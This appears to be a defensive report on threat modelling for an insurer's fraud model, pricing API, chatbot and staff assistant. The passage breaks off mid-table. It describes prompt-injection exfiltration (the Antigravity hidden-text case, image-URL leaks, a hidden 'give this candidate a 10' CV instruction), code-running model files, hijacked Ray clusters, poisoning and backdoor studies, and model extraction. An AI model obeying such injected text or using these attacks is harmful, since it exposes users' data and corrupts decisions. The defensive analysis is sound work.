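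NIST does not appear to have published a full draft since the January outline. It first planned one for early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, then used the outline to move the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. On 20 October 2026, the outline was still the newest document on the project's page. NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* that day because an executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST also changed "predictive AI" to "predictive SI", but did not alter its earlier documents.

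ETSI, a European standards organisation, already has a complete guide. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explains how to meet a set of baseline requirements, which ETSI has since issued as a European Standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Under each requirement, the guide has advice for four scenarios:

- A chatbot app, which an organisation builds on another company's language model for its staff or customers.
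- Fraud detection, in which a software company takes an openly available classifier, trains it further and runs it on financial transactions.
- A language-model provider, which develops a new model and sells access to it.
- An open-access language model, which a small organisation develops or adapts for a specialist purpose.

ETSI thus sorts by the kind of model and the organisation's place in the supply chain. Fixing both in advance lets it give specific advice. It tells the chatbot team to model the risks of functions the team doesn't use, such as image input in a text-only chatbot. It tells the fraud team to cover both the live system and the development environment, where an attacker could poison the data or tamper with the model.

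Some of Tarnbrook's systems fit these scenarios better than others. The fraud score clearly belongs under fraud detection. The staff assistant is an internal chatbot, so it could go under the chatbot scenario, but it could also go under open-access models, where ETSI puts a law firm that combines an open model with its confidential casework. The quote API has no obvious place, so its team would have to take the threats to the model from the fraud scenario and the advice about callers, such as limits on how many requests they can send, from the provider scenario.

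A scenario can also cover systems of the same type that carry very different risks. ETSI rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot app that helps with recruitment and a low risk for one that summarises internal documents.

The OWASP AI Exchange, a guide to AI security by more than 170 contributors, provides a decision tree, so a team doesn't have to match its system to a scenario. Each answer to a question about the system adds threats to the team's list or leaves them out. The table gives Tarnbrook's answers to six of the questions, assuming that it trained its two predictive models itself and that the staff assistant uses a ready-made language model.

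| Question | Nightly fraud score | Price-quote API | Customer chatbot | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative? | No | No | Yes: direct and indirect prompt injection | Yes: direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Who trains the model? | Tarnbrook: data poisoning | Tarnbrook: data poisoning | The supplier: a model that someone corrupted before delivery | An outside developer: a model that someone corrupted before delivery |
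| Does the system add data to the model's input? | No | No | Yes: tampering with the system prompt or stored data | Yes: tampering with the passages or embeddings |
| Does the model do a classification task? | Yes: evasion | No, it estimates a price | No | No |
| Can the output trigger actions? | Yes: payments | Yes: a price that can become part of a contract | Yes: refunds and address changes | No |
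| Did Tarnbrook train a model worth stealing? | Yes: model theft | Yes: model theft | No | No |

A team can answer these questions from a description of its system, without knowing the attacks beforehand. It can also use the tree to discard threats. For example, attacks that reconstruct training data don't matter if the data isn't sensitive. The OWASP AI Exchange reports many cases of organisations defending themselves against threats that don't matter to them. The Exchange also advises teams to consider an attacker's motive. Spammers gain from misleading a spam filter, but a patient usually gains nothing from misleading a model that diagnoses skin disease.

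However, a literal answer can lead a team to miss a threat. A caller who searches the quote API for underpriced quotes is making much the same attack as evasion, but a team might rule evasion out because the OWASP AI Exchange links it to classification and the pricing model does not classify anything.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing company, sorts systems by how much of the model and its data the organisation owns. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, also known as the Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix, has five scopes:

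1. Staff use a public AI service, such as a chat website.
2. The organisation buys business software with generative AI built in.
3. The organisation builds its own application on another company's model.
4. The organisation trains another company's model further on its own data.
5. The organisation trains a model from scratch.

The scope indicates who has to do the security work. In Scopes 1 and 2, the organisation relies mostly on the supplier's terms and has to find out how the supplier deals with risks. From Scope 3 upwards, it does its own threat modelling. In Scopes 4 and 5, it also has to deal with having its own data inside the model. AWS says that if a customer asks a company to erase their record, the only fully effective way is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model.

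AWS's example of Scope 3 is a customer-support chatbot that retrieves passages from the company's own data. Tarnbrook's chatbot and its staff assistant would probably both fall under Scope 3, although the chatbot can pay refunds and the assistant can only write text. The fraud and pricing models come closest to Scope 5, but AWS wrote that scope for generative models.

None of these four schemes sorts systems by whether the model runs on a schedule or answers at once, which is the most important difference between Tarnbrook's two predictive systems. NIST would give both the same overlay, including a control that stops outsiders from learning about the model through its answers. The quote API needs that control urgently, but the fraud score hardly needs it, because claimants never see their scores.

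Protecting stored data matters more for the fraud score than for the quote API. A claim can wait in the database for hours before the model reads it, and other programs can change the records it depends on during that time. A quote request is over in under a second. Timing also determines which controls are practical. NIST recommends automated real-time monitoring for predictive systems in general, which suits the API. The nightly job could have a slower, more thorough check before any payment goes out.

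Supporters of the type view could reply that this is a gap in the current lists, which someone could fill by writing one list for batch systems and another for real-time systems. More types would make each list more accurate, but experts would have more lists to maintain and users would find it harder to choose between them. NIST has been moving towards fewer types. Its concept paper had four predictive use cases, which differed in who hosted the model and where the data came from, and the January outline merged them into two.

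### Starting from what the system can do

The main argument against starting from the type of system is that a system can change while its label stays the same. Tarnbrook's staff assistant is a search tool that only reads. If an engineer let it send emails so that handlers could reply to claimants faster, Tarnbrook would still call it the staff assistant, and it would still use the same model. But hostile instructions in a claimant's letter could then make it email another person's medical report to a stranger.

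The OWASP AI Exchange accepts much of this argument, even though its decision tree begins with the type of model. It advises against treating agents as a single category, because they range from a camera that opens a door to a program that plans and acts in a loop without supervision. It recommends looking at each system's properties, such as whether the model can trigger actions, whether untrusted data comes in, and whether any action can send data out.

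The programmer and blogger Simon Willison turned these considerations into a short test. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can steal a user's data if an AI system combines three capabilities:

- It has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written or altered.
- It can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data out.

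One of Willison's posts tagged “lethal-trifecta” describes a 2025 attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, a programming tool from Google. A guide on a web page contained the attacker's instructions in type one pixel high. When the tool's language model read the page, it collected passwords and code from the user's files, then sent them out by opening a malicious website in a browser.

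The attack needs all three capabilities. If the tool had not read the web page, it would not have received the attacker's instructions. Without access to the files, it would have had nothing to steal, and without the browser, it could not have delivered what it found. An engineer can therefore prevent this kind of theft by removing any one capability. This is the strongest point in favour of the capability view, because the engineer does not have to predict what the attacker will write or how the model will respond.

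Teams can easily overlook the third capability because it doesn't require an email tool. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of an answer that includes an image from the attacker's server. The model writes the stolen data into the image's web address, and the reader's browser sends the data to the attacker when it requests the image. The table applies the test to Tarnbrook's four systems.

| System | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out | Result |
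|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly fraud score | Yes: claims | Yes: claim forms, photographs and invoices | No: the scores go to an internal table | Two of three, and the model can't follow written instructions |
| Price-quote API | No customer records | Yes: requests from anyone | Yes: prices, but only as numbers | Two of three, and the model can't follow written instructions |
| Customer chatbot | Yes: any customer's record | Yes: customers' messages and text from tools | Yes: replies, including any links or images | All three |
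| Staff assistant | Yes: every claim file | Yes: letters and reports from outsiders | Only if answers can contain links or outside images | All three, unless Tarnbrook blocks links and images |

With the chatbot, the attacker and the recipient can be the same person, such as a customer who asks for someone else's record and reads it in the reply. Tarnbrook could prevent this by replacing the chatbot's account with one that can open only the logged-in customer's record. For the staff assistant, the easiest fix is to display answers as plain text, so that the browser never contacts an outside server.

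A system that passes the test is safe only from this one kind of theft. A claimant can still write a false claim that gets a low fraud score, and a competitor can still copy the pricing model. The test also doesn't cover harmful actions that reveal no data, such as issuing a refund that Tarnbrook doesn't owe.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a single session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, the agent should work only under supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by some other reliable check. The OWASP AI Exchange includes the rule among its structural defences against prompt injection.

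Tarnbrook's chatbot has all three properties. Under the rule, staff would have to approve each refund and address change, unless Tarnbrook found another reliable check or removed one of the properties. Once Tarnbrook blocks links and images, the staff assistant has only two of the properties, so it could work without approval.

Two properties can still be enough to cause harm. A claimant's letter might contain hidden text that makes the staff assistant say there were no earlier claims for water damage. The assistant does not change or send anything, but a handler who believes the answer may pay a claim that Tarnbrook should have refused.

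Both tests require yes-or-no answers. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* instead distinguishes four degrees of independence and illustrates each with an assistant that arranges meetings.

| Scope | What the meeting assistant does |
|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Finds times when everyone is free, but can't book a meeting |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Proposes a time and waits for a person's approval before it sends invitations |
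| 3. Supervised agency | Books the meeting by itself once a person has asked for one |
| 4. Full agency | Notices in the notes of one meeting that people agreed to another, and sends the invitations without a request |

AWS recommends stricter controls as agency increases. For instance, an ordinary login and a read-only account are enough in the lower scopes, but an agent in the higher scopes needs its own identity that the system keeps verifying. AWS also wants to prevent an agent from doing more for someone than that person is allowed to do, which is the risk with the chatbot's account at Tarnbrook.

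The ownership matrix puts the staff assistant and the chatbot together, but the agency matrix puts the assistant in Scope 1 and the chatbot in Scope 3. The chatbot is in Scope 3 because a customer starts the conversation and the chatbot can then issue a refund without approval. If staff had to approve each refund, the chatbot would move to Scope 2. However, the scopes do not depend on who wrote the text the system reads. An assistant that searches only the staff handbook is in Scope 1 along with one that searches claimants' letters, so a team would need the trifecta test as well.

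AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* covers how to enforce limits on an agent. It summarises the company's reply to NIST's January 2026 request for advice. Two of the principles carry over from ordinary software: developers should follow secure practices for every component, and conventional controls still apply.

The principle AWS considers most important is that organisations should start with deterministic controls outside the model. The £50 limit in the refund tool is one such control. If the limit were only in the chatbot's system prompt, a customer might talk the model out of following it. AWS calls the full set of these controls a "security box", and every interaction between the agent and the outside world has to pass through it. Brauchler's advice to treat the model as a possible attacker leads to the same design.

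The last principle is to give an agent more independence gradually, based on its record. At first, a person makes every decision with serious consequences, such as whether to make a payment. The organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and how it turned out. If the agent's recommendations prove reliable for one kind of operation, staff can switch to reviewing those operations afterwards, and eventually the agent can perform them alone. Tarnbrook might stop requiring staff approval for small refunds but still require it for address changes.

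AWS warns that people who have to approve too many requests start approving them automatically. This is a problem for the Rule of Two, which relies heavily on human approval when an agent has all three properties. For example, a clerk who approved three hundred refunds an hour would give Tarnbrook little protection.

The evidence for these principles is thin. AWS bases them on its own experience, gives no measurements, and sells a product that provides the controls it recommends. It also suggests that specialised agents may one day replace some of the fixed rules, which would bring back some of the uncertainty the rules are meant to remove.

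A capability test also needs a complete list of what the system can do. Tarnbrook's team might list the chatbot's address tool and forget that the tool affects the fraud job. The OWASP AI Exchange tells designers to assume that a weakness in one part of an agent system can spread to others. It adds that an agent with many tools can combine them in more ways than anyone can list in advance. A team that wants to know everything its chatbot can affect will probably need a data-flow diagram after all.

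### Where the four views disagree

People disagree about whether the main exposure is the model or the accounts, tools and data stores around it. Those who start from the model and its data worry most about what it has learned. Those who start from the diagram or from capabilities assume that the model will sometimes fail and try to limit the consequences. That approach works well for a chatbot with a refund tool but is less useful for the quote API, whose only action is to return a price.

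Guidance also differs on how far an organisation can rely on filtering out hostile input. ETSI gives the example of an organisation that responds to a wave of prompt injection by developing its own filters. AWS uses filters too, but only in addition to controls outside the model, and the OWASP AI Exchange tells designers to assume that some attacks will get past filters. The Rule of Two would restrict useful products for little benefit if filters caught nearly every attack, but limits on what the system can do are the safer choice if determined attackers can usually get past filters, as tests of such defences can show.

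The word "internal" is also disputed. ETSI's low rating for a chatbot that summarises internal documents makes sense if the organisation's own staff wrote them. Tarnbrook's claim files are internal in that only staff can search them, but outsiders wrote many of the documents. The OWASP AI Exchange treats anything that can enter a search index as a possible route for an attack, whoever is allowed to search it. On that reasoning, the low rating would suit an assistant that reads the staff handbook but not one that reads claim files.

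It is also unclear how much ready-made lists help. A team without a machine learning specialist may never think of model extraction unless a list includes it. But it may also stop looking at the end of the list, or dismiss a real threat because of how a question is worded, as could happen with evasion and the quote API. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the team already knows.

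## Batch scoring: attacks on the data pipeline and attacks on the model

None of the ready-made lists treats batch scoring as a separate type, so a team must work out most of the threats from the data flow. Because a scheduled job reads stored data, the threat model depends mainly on who can write to each store.

### The data flow and who can write to it

Tarnbrook's fraud job scores about 40,000 claims a night. Before it starts, a program turns each claim into a row in a feature table, with columns such as the repair cost, the number of earlier claims and the days since the policy began. A scheduler (software that starts jobs at set times) then launches the job on a cluster (a group of servers that share the work). The job fetches the approved model file from a registry of model versions, scores every row and writes the scores to a results table.

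The investigators' conclusions later become the labels, or correct answers, in the next training set.

| Point in the flow | Who can write there | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Source systems | Claimants, garages and clinics; claims staff; the chatbot, through its address tool | Between outsiders and Tarnbrook's databases |
| Feature table | The program that computes the features; data engineers | Between the claims databases and the data science systems |
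| Scheduler | The engineers who manage it, and anyone who steals their credentials | Between the people who set up jobs and the accounts the jobs use |
| Model registry | Data scientists and the training job; indirectly, the supplier of any downloaded model | Between the training environment and the live system |
| Scoring job and cluster | The engineers who run the servers; any code inside the model file | Between the author of the file and the job's account |
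| Results table | The scoring job; database administrators | Between the scoring job and the payment program |
| Decisions | The payment program; investigators | Between Tarnbrook and its bank |
| Training labels | Investigators; database administrators | Between the claims department and the training environment |

A team's diagram can easily omit the path from investigations back to training, because that path runs in the opposite direction to the nightly job. Investigators see only the claims with high scores. If engineers label all the others honest, the next training set will include every undetected fraud as an honest claim, and the model may learn to pass similar claims.

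### Attacks that need no queries

Claimants never see their scores, which makes model extraction and membership inference impractical for outsiders and evasion much slower. A claimant learns only whether Tarnbrook paid promptly or sent an investigator, and each attempt requires a policy, a plausible loss and at least a day. But an employee who can copy the model file can test as many claims as they like on their own computer.

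Five kinds of attack remain, and none of them requires access to scores:

- **Altered source records.** A garage splits one large invoice into three small ones, or an intruder deletes a customer's earlier claims.
- **Poisoned labels.** A corrupt investigator closes fraudulent cases as honest, so that the next model passes others like them.
- **A malicious model file.** An intruder replaces the file in the registry, or an engineer downloads one that contains hostile code.
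- **A compromised scheduler or cluster.** An intruder runs a program under the scoring job's account, or makes the scheduler use an outdated model.
- **Changed results.** A database administrator changes a score from 0.91 to 0.08 after the job has finished.

An attacker can change a result without knowing machine learning or altering the model, its file or its training data. A team that looks only for attacks on models will miss this.

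### Model files that run code

A model file can contain a program as well as numbers. Many Python tools save models with pickle, a format that stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call functions, so an attacker can add an instruction that runs an operating-system command. The command runs with the job's permissions when the job loads the file, before the model has scored anything. At Tarnbrook, it could read every claim and change any score. It would also run every night, because the job reloads the model each time.

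An obvious remedy is a format that stores only data. To find out how well this works, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined five widely used frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five websites that distribute models. They focused on Keras's "safe mode" and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Both save a complete model, are advertised as secure, and describe the model's structure in JSON, a text format for data.

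The researchers read the source code of both tools and found six previously unknown flaws, three in each. All six let an attacker run any code on the victim's computer. In one Keras attack, the file contained no code, but its JSON text had the name of a Python function where a neural network layer should be. That function runs operating-system commands, and Keras called it while rebuilding the model, after checking only that the name belonged to a function.

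The developers of both tools have fixed the flaws, although the researchers got round the initial Keras fix by using functions inside Keras itself. A member of Google's security team told them, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

Scanners offered limited help. Hugging Face was the only one of the five websites documented to scan uploads, so the researchers uploaded their attacks there, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled two of the Skops attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It also labelled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe".

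In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the code turned on safe mode. The number who worried that the file might run code fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and came from social media and personal contacts, but the answers suggest that the word "safe" reassures people more than it should.

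If Tarnbrook's fraud model is a set of decision trees built with XGBoost, a better option is to save it in XGBoost's standard format. That format stores no executable code and the model's structure is fixed, so a file has little room for hostile instructions. But the XGBoost documentation recommends pickle for some kinds of distributed training, and using it would bring the risk back. Tarnbrook would also need to check any other model the job loads, such as a downloaded one that analyses claimants' photographs.

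Code can also run after loading, for instance when the model makes a prediction. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's use into loading, inference (making predictions) and training, and argues that each phase normally needs only a few kinds of access to the computer. For example, loading a model from a local file should not require contacting a remote server.

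Their tool runs a model and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a program. It reports any request outside a list of expected ones. The researchers built the lists from 600 harmless models that they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then ran three tests:

- They tried 31 demonstration attacks on Keras, PyTorch and TensorFlow, some at loading and some at inference. The tool detected all of them.
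- They loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. The tool flagged 23, and a manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious.
- They compared the tool with five others on 334 models. It made no errors under their own definition of a malicious model, which requires an attempt to compromise the computer. Under the labels that earlier researchers had used, it missed 21 of 80, most of which only printed a message.

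The 23 files amount to about 3 in 10,000. The true number could be higher, because the researchers inspected only the files that the tool flagged, and the large test covered only loading. Their threat model includes attacks during training, but they did not test any. They also did not test scikit-learn or XGBoost, which suit tables like Tarnbrook's. A careful attacker might also write code that detects the monitoring and does nothing until the monitoring stops.

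Even so, the approach suits a batch job. Monitoring added up to about three seconds on the researchers' laptop, which is too long for a live price quote but makes no difference to an overnight job.

### Attacks on compute clusters

An attacker who controls the cluster doesn't need a malicious model file. Ray is open-source software that spreads a computing job over many machines, and companies use it to train models and to run them in batches. By default, anyone who could reach a Ray cluster over the network could submit a job to it without logging in. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, considered this acceptable because it expected users to keep their clusters on private networks, but some users left them open to the internet.

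In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported a campaign it called ShadowRay, in which attackers mined cryptocurrency on exposed clusters and stole credentials from them. In November 2025, it reported a successor, ShadowRay 2.0. The attackers exploited the same weakness to build a network of hijacked clusters that automatically searched for more victims.

Mining mainly uses up the victim's computing power. But someone who can submit a mining job can also submit a job that rewrites the score table, if the cluster's account has permission. Tarnbrook should therefore keep the cluster off the internet, require a login for every job, and give the scoring job an account that can read one feature table and write one results table. Separating the accounts for training, scoring and monitoring, as NIST advises, would also stop an intruder in one of them from covering their tracks in the others.

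### How much poisoned data an attack needs

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data needed to attack a language model as a share of its training data. On that view, larger training sets offer some protection because an attacker has to plant more documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it read the phrase.

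The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team found a similar pattern when it fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples). Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

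The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the model and the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant a hidden tool call in a model with 4 billion parameters. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and did not establish whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

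How neural networks learn may partly explain this. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a very small model mathematically. Let π be the share of poisoned records and α the strength of the trigger, meaning how far it moves a record from normal ones. In a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, the attack reaches a given success rate when πα² reaches a certain level. In a model that also learns its own features, as neural networks do, the threshold applies to πα⁴ instead.

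An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poisoned data therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong against the other. This makes small amounts of poison more dangerous than linear estimates suggest. The theory does not fully explain the result of Souly and colleagues, because it still predicts that the share of poisoned data matters if the trigger stays the same. The supporting experiments used artificial data and images.

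Tarnbrook's claims are rows in a table, with fixed columns and a limited range of believable values, so a trigger has to be a combination of values that Tarnbrook would accept. Honest claims may contain the same combination, and their correct labels then counteract the poisoned ones. An attacker poisoning documents can avoid this problem by using a phrase so unusual that it appears nowhere else in the training data.

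*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on poisoning tabular data. Alparslan cut 30 public datasets to at most 3,000 rows each and trained models on up to 2,400 of those rows. To try to make a model misclassify a target row, he replaced one training row with an exact copy of the target with the wrong label. He counted only targets that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

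| Model | How it works | Predictions that one false row reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Many decision trees vote | 98.7% |
| CatBoost | Decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones | 52% |
| Logistic regression | A weighted sum of the inputs | 1.8% |

Adding the same copy with its correct label reversed no predictions in these three models, so the wrong label caused the effect. The random forest was probably so vulnerable because, at common default settings, each tree keeps splitting the data until it isolates individual rows. About 63% of the trees train on any given row, so a majority send the target to the branch that holds its false copy.

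If this is right, more data would do little to protect Tarnbrook unless it included honest claims identical to the target. Requiring each branch to end in a group of, say, at least twenty claims would help more, because honest claims could then outvote a false one. Alparslan also expects that stricter settings might help, but he did not test them.

To succeed, an attacker has to know every value in the target claim and get a copy of it into the training data with a label they choose. An employee who records case outcomes and has an accomplice file a claim is best placed to do this. An outsider could try to use the feedback from unexamined claims, but would first need one fraudulent claim to succeed.

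Alparslan mainly studies tabular foundation models, a newer kind of pretrained model that classifies a new row by comparing it with labelled rows the user supplies at prediction time, without retraining. One false row reversed 53% of predictions for one such model and 65% for another, and three reversed nearly all. If Tarnbrook adopted such a model and gave it the live claims table, a false label would take effect the same night instead of at the next retraining, and the attacker could delete it in the morning.

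Backdoor attacks on models trained on tabular data have had mixed results. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) tested them on neural networks and gradient-boosted decision trees, using one dataset of health insurance claims and another of car insurance fraud. The attack worked well on the models for one dataset, even with a few added records, and poorly on the models for the other.

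Some triggers are easier to hide than others. A customer can misstate their weight slightly without raising suspicion, but an insurer can look up the weight of a car. In *CatBack* (2025), a backdoor designed for tabular data succeeded more than 80% of the time in most tests on one dataset, and increasing the share of poisoned records raised the success rate only slightly.

The evidence on language models therefore suggests that a small number of false records could be harmful, but it doesn't establish how many would affect Tarnbrook's model. A year of claims would give Tarnbrook 14.6 million training records, and 250 false ones would be less than 0.002% of them. It can't assume that so small a share is harmless. The experiments on tabular data suggest that the type of model matters a great deal, and one well-chosen record can be enough to change one decision.

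### Delayed detection

Suppose a Tarnbrook analyst checks the fraud scores once a week, and something corrupts every score from the first night after a check. The job will have produced up to 7 × 40,000 = 280,000 bad scores by the next check. Even if the analyst stops that morning's payments, the payment program will already have acted on 240,000 of them. A check every morning before payment would limit the bad scores to 40,000, and none would lead to a payment.

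This is the worst case for faults that affect every score. A thief, however, has good reason to change very few. If someone lowers 20 scores in a week from 0.9 to 0.1, the weekly average moves by less than 0.0001. An analyst who reviews 500 of the 280,000 scores at random has about a 3.5% chance of seeing any of the 20. More frequent checks of the same kind would not help much, so Tarnbrook needs controls that can detect a change to a single record.

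### What four controls would catch

**Signed model files.** When a data scientist approves a model, a program uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file. The scoring job verifies the signature and rejects the file if anyone has changed it. It must do this before loading the file, because loading can run hostile code. The signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since approval, so it doesn't protect against a model that was poisoned or malicious before then.

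**Row-level provenance.** For every label, score and row in the feature table, Tarnbrook logs which source records it came from, who last changed them and when. An investigator can then see that somebody deleted three earlier claims an hour before the job ran, or that one employee supplied an unusual number of "honest" labels. The log has to be stored where the people whose changes it records can't edit it. Alparslan recommends this kind of record partly because an attacker may remove a false row after it has had its effect. Provenance doesn't reveal false information that was in the claim from the start.

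Alparslan also suggests searching for exact copies of a row before the model scores it. The search found every false row in his experiments and raised an alarm for about 2% of rows when there was no attack. At that rate, Tarnbrook would have 800 alarms a night, so it might apply the check only to large claims. An attacker could avoid the check by changing a value slightly.

Tarnbrook keeps a **held-out control set** of a few thousand old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. It never trains on them, and the job scores them every night along with the new claims. If their scores change, the model or the program that computes the features has changed.

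A control set is much less useful against a targeted attack. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a small language model's accuracy on an ordinary test set stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% regardless of how many poisoned examples it was trained on, even when the backdoor worked fully. Alparslan found that his attack left the tabular foundation models almost as accurate as before on all other rows.

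In a staged release, the payment program pays 2,000 of the low-scoring claims and holds the rest until an employee has compared the night's scores with those of earlier nights and reviewed a sample. A fault that affects every score can then reach at most 2,000 payments before the review. The delay of a few hours is acceptable for claims.

| Attack | Signed model file | Row-level provenance | Control set | Staged release |
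|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant lies on the form | No | No | No | Only if the claim is in the sample |
| Someone edits a stored claim | No | Yes | No | Only if many claims change |
| Someone plants false labels | No | Shows who entered them | Only if accuracy falls generally | Only if many scores change |
| Someone replaces the model file | Yes | No | If the control scores change | If many scores change |
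| An intruder controls the cluster | No, because they can skip the check | Only if the log is elsewhere | Only if they alter the control scores | Limits the loss if many scores change |
| Someone edits the results table | No | Yes, if it covers scores | No | Only if many scores change |

Provenance is the only one of the four that deals directly with small changes to stored records. It also takes the most work, because every program that writes to the data has to identify itself. None of the four reliably detects a false claim submitted through the normal form. To catch those claims, Tarnbrook still depends on its investigators and on evidence from outside the claim, such as a call to the garage.

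### Batch jobs that use a language model

Suppose Tarnbrook's personnel department collects CVs during the day, and a nightly job asks a language model to rate each applicant from 1 to 10. One applicant adds an instruction to their CV, in white text on a white background, to give this candidate a 10. A person who opens the CV sees nothing unusual, but the program that extracts the text passes the instruction to the model. This is indirect prompt injection, even though nobody chats with the model.

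The applicant never sees the rating but can take an interview invitation as a sign that the trick may have worked. The applicant can also send the same text to many employers. At Tarnbrook, nobody reads the model's answers as it writes them. If recruiters look only at candidates who score 8 or more, they will never see the people whom the false 10 displaced.

The controls for the fraud score need some changes before they can be used for CV ratings. Signing the model file doesn't help, because the model is working as its developer intended. A control set of ordinary CVs would get ordinary ratings, so it wouldn't reveal the attack. Provenance would show that the CV came from the applicant, which the department already knows.

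Tarnbrook can do more by restricting what the model reads and writes. The job could make an image of each page and extract only the text a person would see. It could rate each CV in a separate request so that one applicant's instructions can't affect another's rating. It could also reject any answer that isn't a number from 1 to 10. An applicant could still write persuasive instructions in visible text, so recruiters should read every shortlisted CV and a random sample of the rest.

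The damage would be greater if the job could also send invitations or update personnel records. A scheduled job with such tools is exposed to the same attacks as a tool-using chatbot, but nobody is there to notice a strange reply.

### Whether the pipeline or the model is the main exposure

Most known real-world attacks have targeted the pipeline. Attackers have uploaded malicious model files to public websites and hijacked compute clusters. The evidence on poisoning comes mostly from experiments, with exceptions such as spammers' attempts to mislead Gmail's filter. An intruder who can already write to the results table also has little reason to poison a model.

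However, attacks on the pipeline are easier to recognise than attacks on the model. A cryptocurrency miner uses processing time, and a malicious file opens a connection that a monitoring tool can record. When a poisoned fraud model approves a false claim, the error looks like any other mistake. The lack of reported poisoning cases may mean attackers rarely poison such models, or that their victims rarely find out.

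The answer also depends on who is attacking. A claimant with no inside help can act only through the claims they submit, so their best opportunity is to exploit the model's errors. An employee or an intruder can attack the pipeline at its easiest point. Tarnbrook has far more claimants than employees, but one employee with access to the results table could do more damage than any single claimant.

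Tarnbrook could get better evidence by sending a random sample of low-scoring claims to its investigators every week. When they found a fraud, engineers would use the provenance records to check whether someone had altered the claim, a label, the model file or the score, or whether the model had been wrong. The sample would also provide reliable labels for claims that nobody would otherwise examine. If several insurers published their counts, others could see which kind of attack costs more.

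A security exercise would give a quicker but narrower answer. Tarnbrook could give one group of testers only the public claim form and another group an ordinary employee's database account, then compare how much money each group could get the system to pay out.

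## Real-time prediction APIs: what an attacker can learn or change by sending queries

Tarnbrook's price-quote API is much easier to probe than its fraud score, because anyone can submit the web form as often as they like and see each price immediately. An API's threat model therefore includes what callers can work out from many answers, as well as weaknesses in the software.

### The path of one request

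Suppose a visitor to a price-comparison site asks Tarnbrook for a quote. The request passes through six steps:

1. The comparison site, which is the client here, sends the driver's age, postcode and type of car to Tarnbrook's gateway, the program that receives all requests from outside.
2. The gateway checks the site's API key and rejects malformed requests. The key identifies the site but not the visitor.
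3. A lookup program adds features that the visitor did not supply, such as the theft rate in that postcode. It keeps recent results in a cache, a temporary store that saves it from fetching the same facts twice.
4. The model server, which is the program that loads the pricing model and runs it, computes a price. It may group several requests so that the processor can handle them together.
5. The gateway sends the price back to the comparison site.
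6. Tarnbrook logs the key, the request, the price and the version of the model.

The trust boundary between the comparison site and the gateway is easy to see, but there is another between the gateway and the model server, which should accept requests only from the gateway. If an engineer leaves the model server open to the internet, a caller can query it directly and bypass the key check, the limits and perhaps the log.

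Sending repeated queries gives the caller a great advantage, because each answer can guide the next query. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that Amazon's prediction service took about a tenth of a second to answer a query. At that speed, a caller who sends one query at a time can collect about 864,000 answers in a day.

### Recovering a model from its answers

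The simplest case of model extraction is logistic regression, a common model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose Tarnbrook had an API that returned the probability p that a driver will make a claim. The model multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the results (written w·x), adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

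Rearranging this gives log(p/(1−p)) = w·x + b, where log is the natural logarithm. The attacker chose x and can read p, so the only unknowns are the weights w and the constant b. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, and each exact answer gives one linear equation. The attacker can therefore solve for the whole model after d + 1 queries, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

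For d = 2, let the features be annual mileage and years without a claim, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Three queries are enough:

| Query (mileage, claim-free years) | Answer p | log(p/(1−p)) | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
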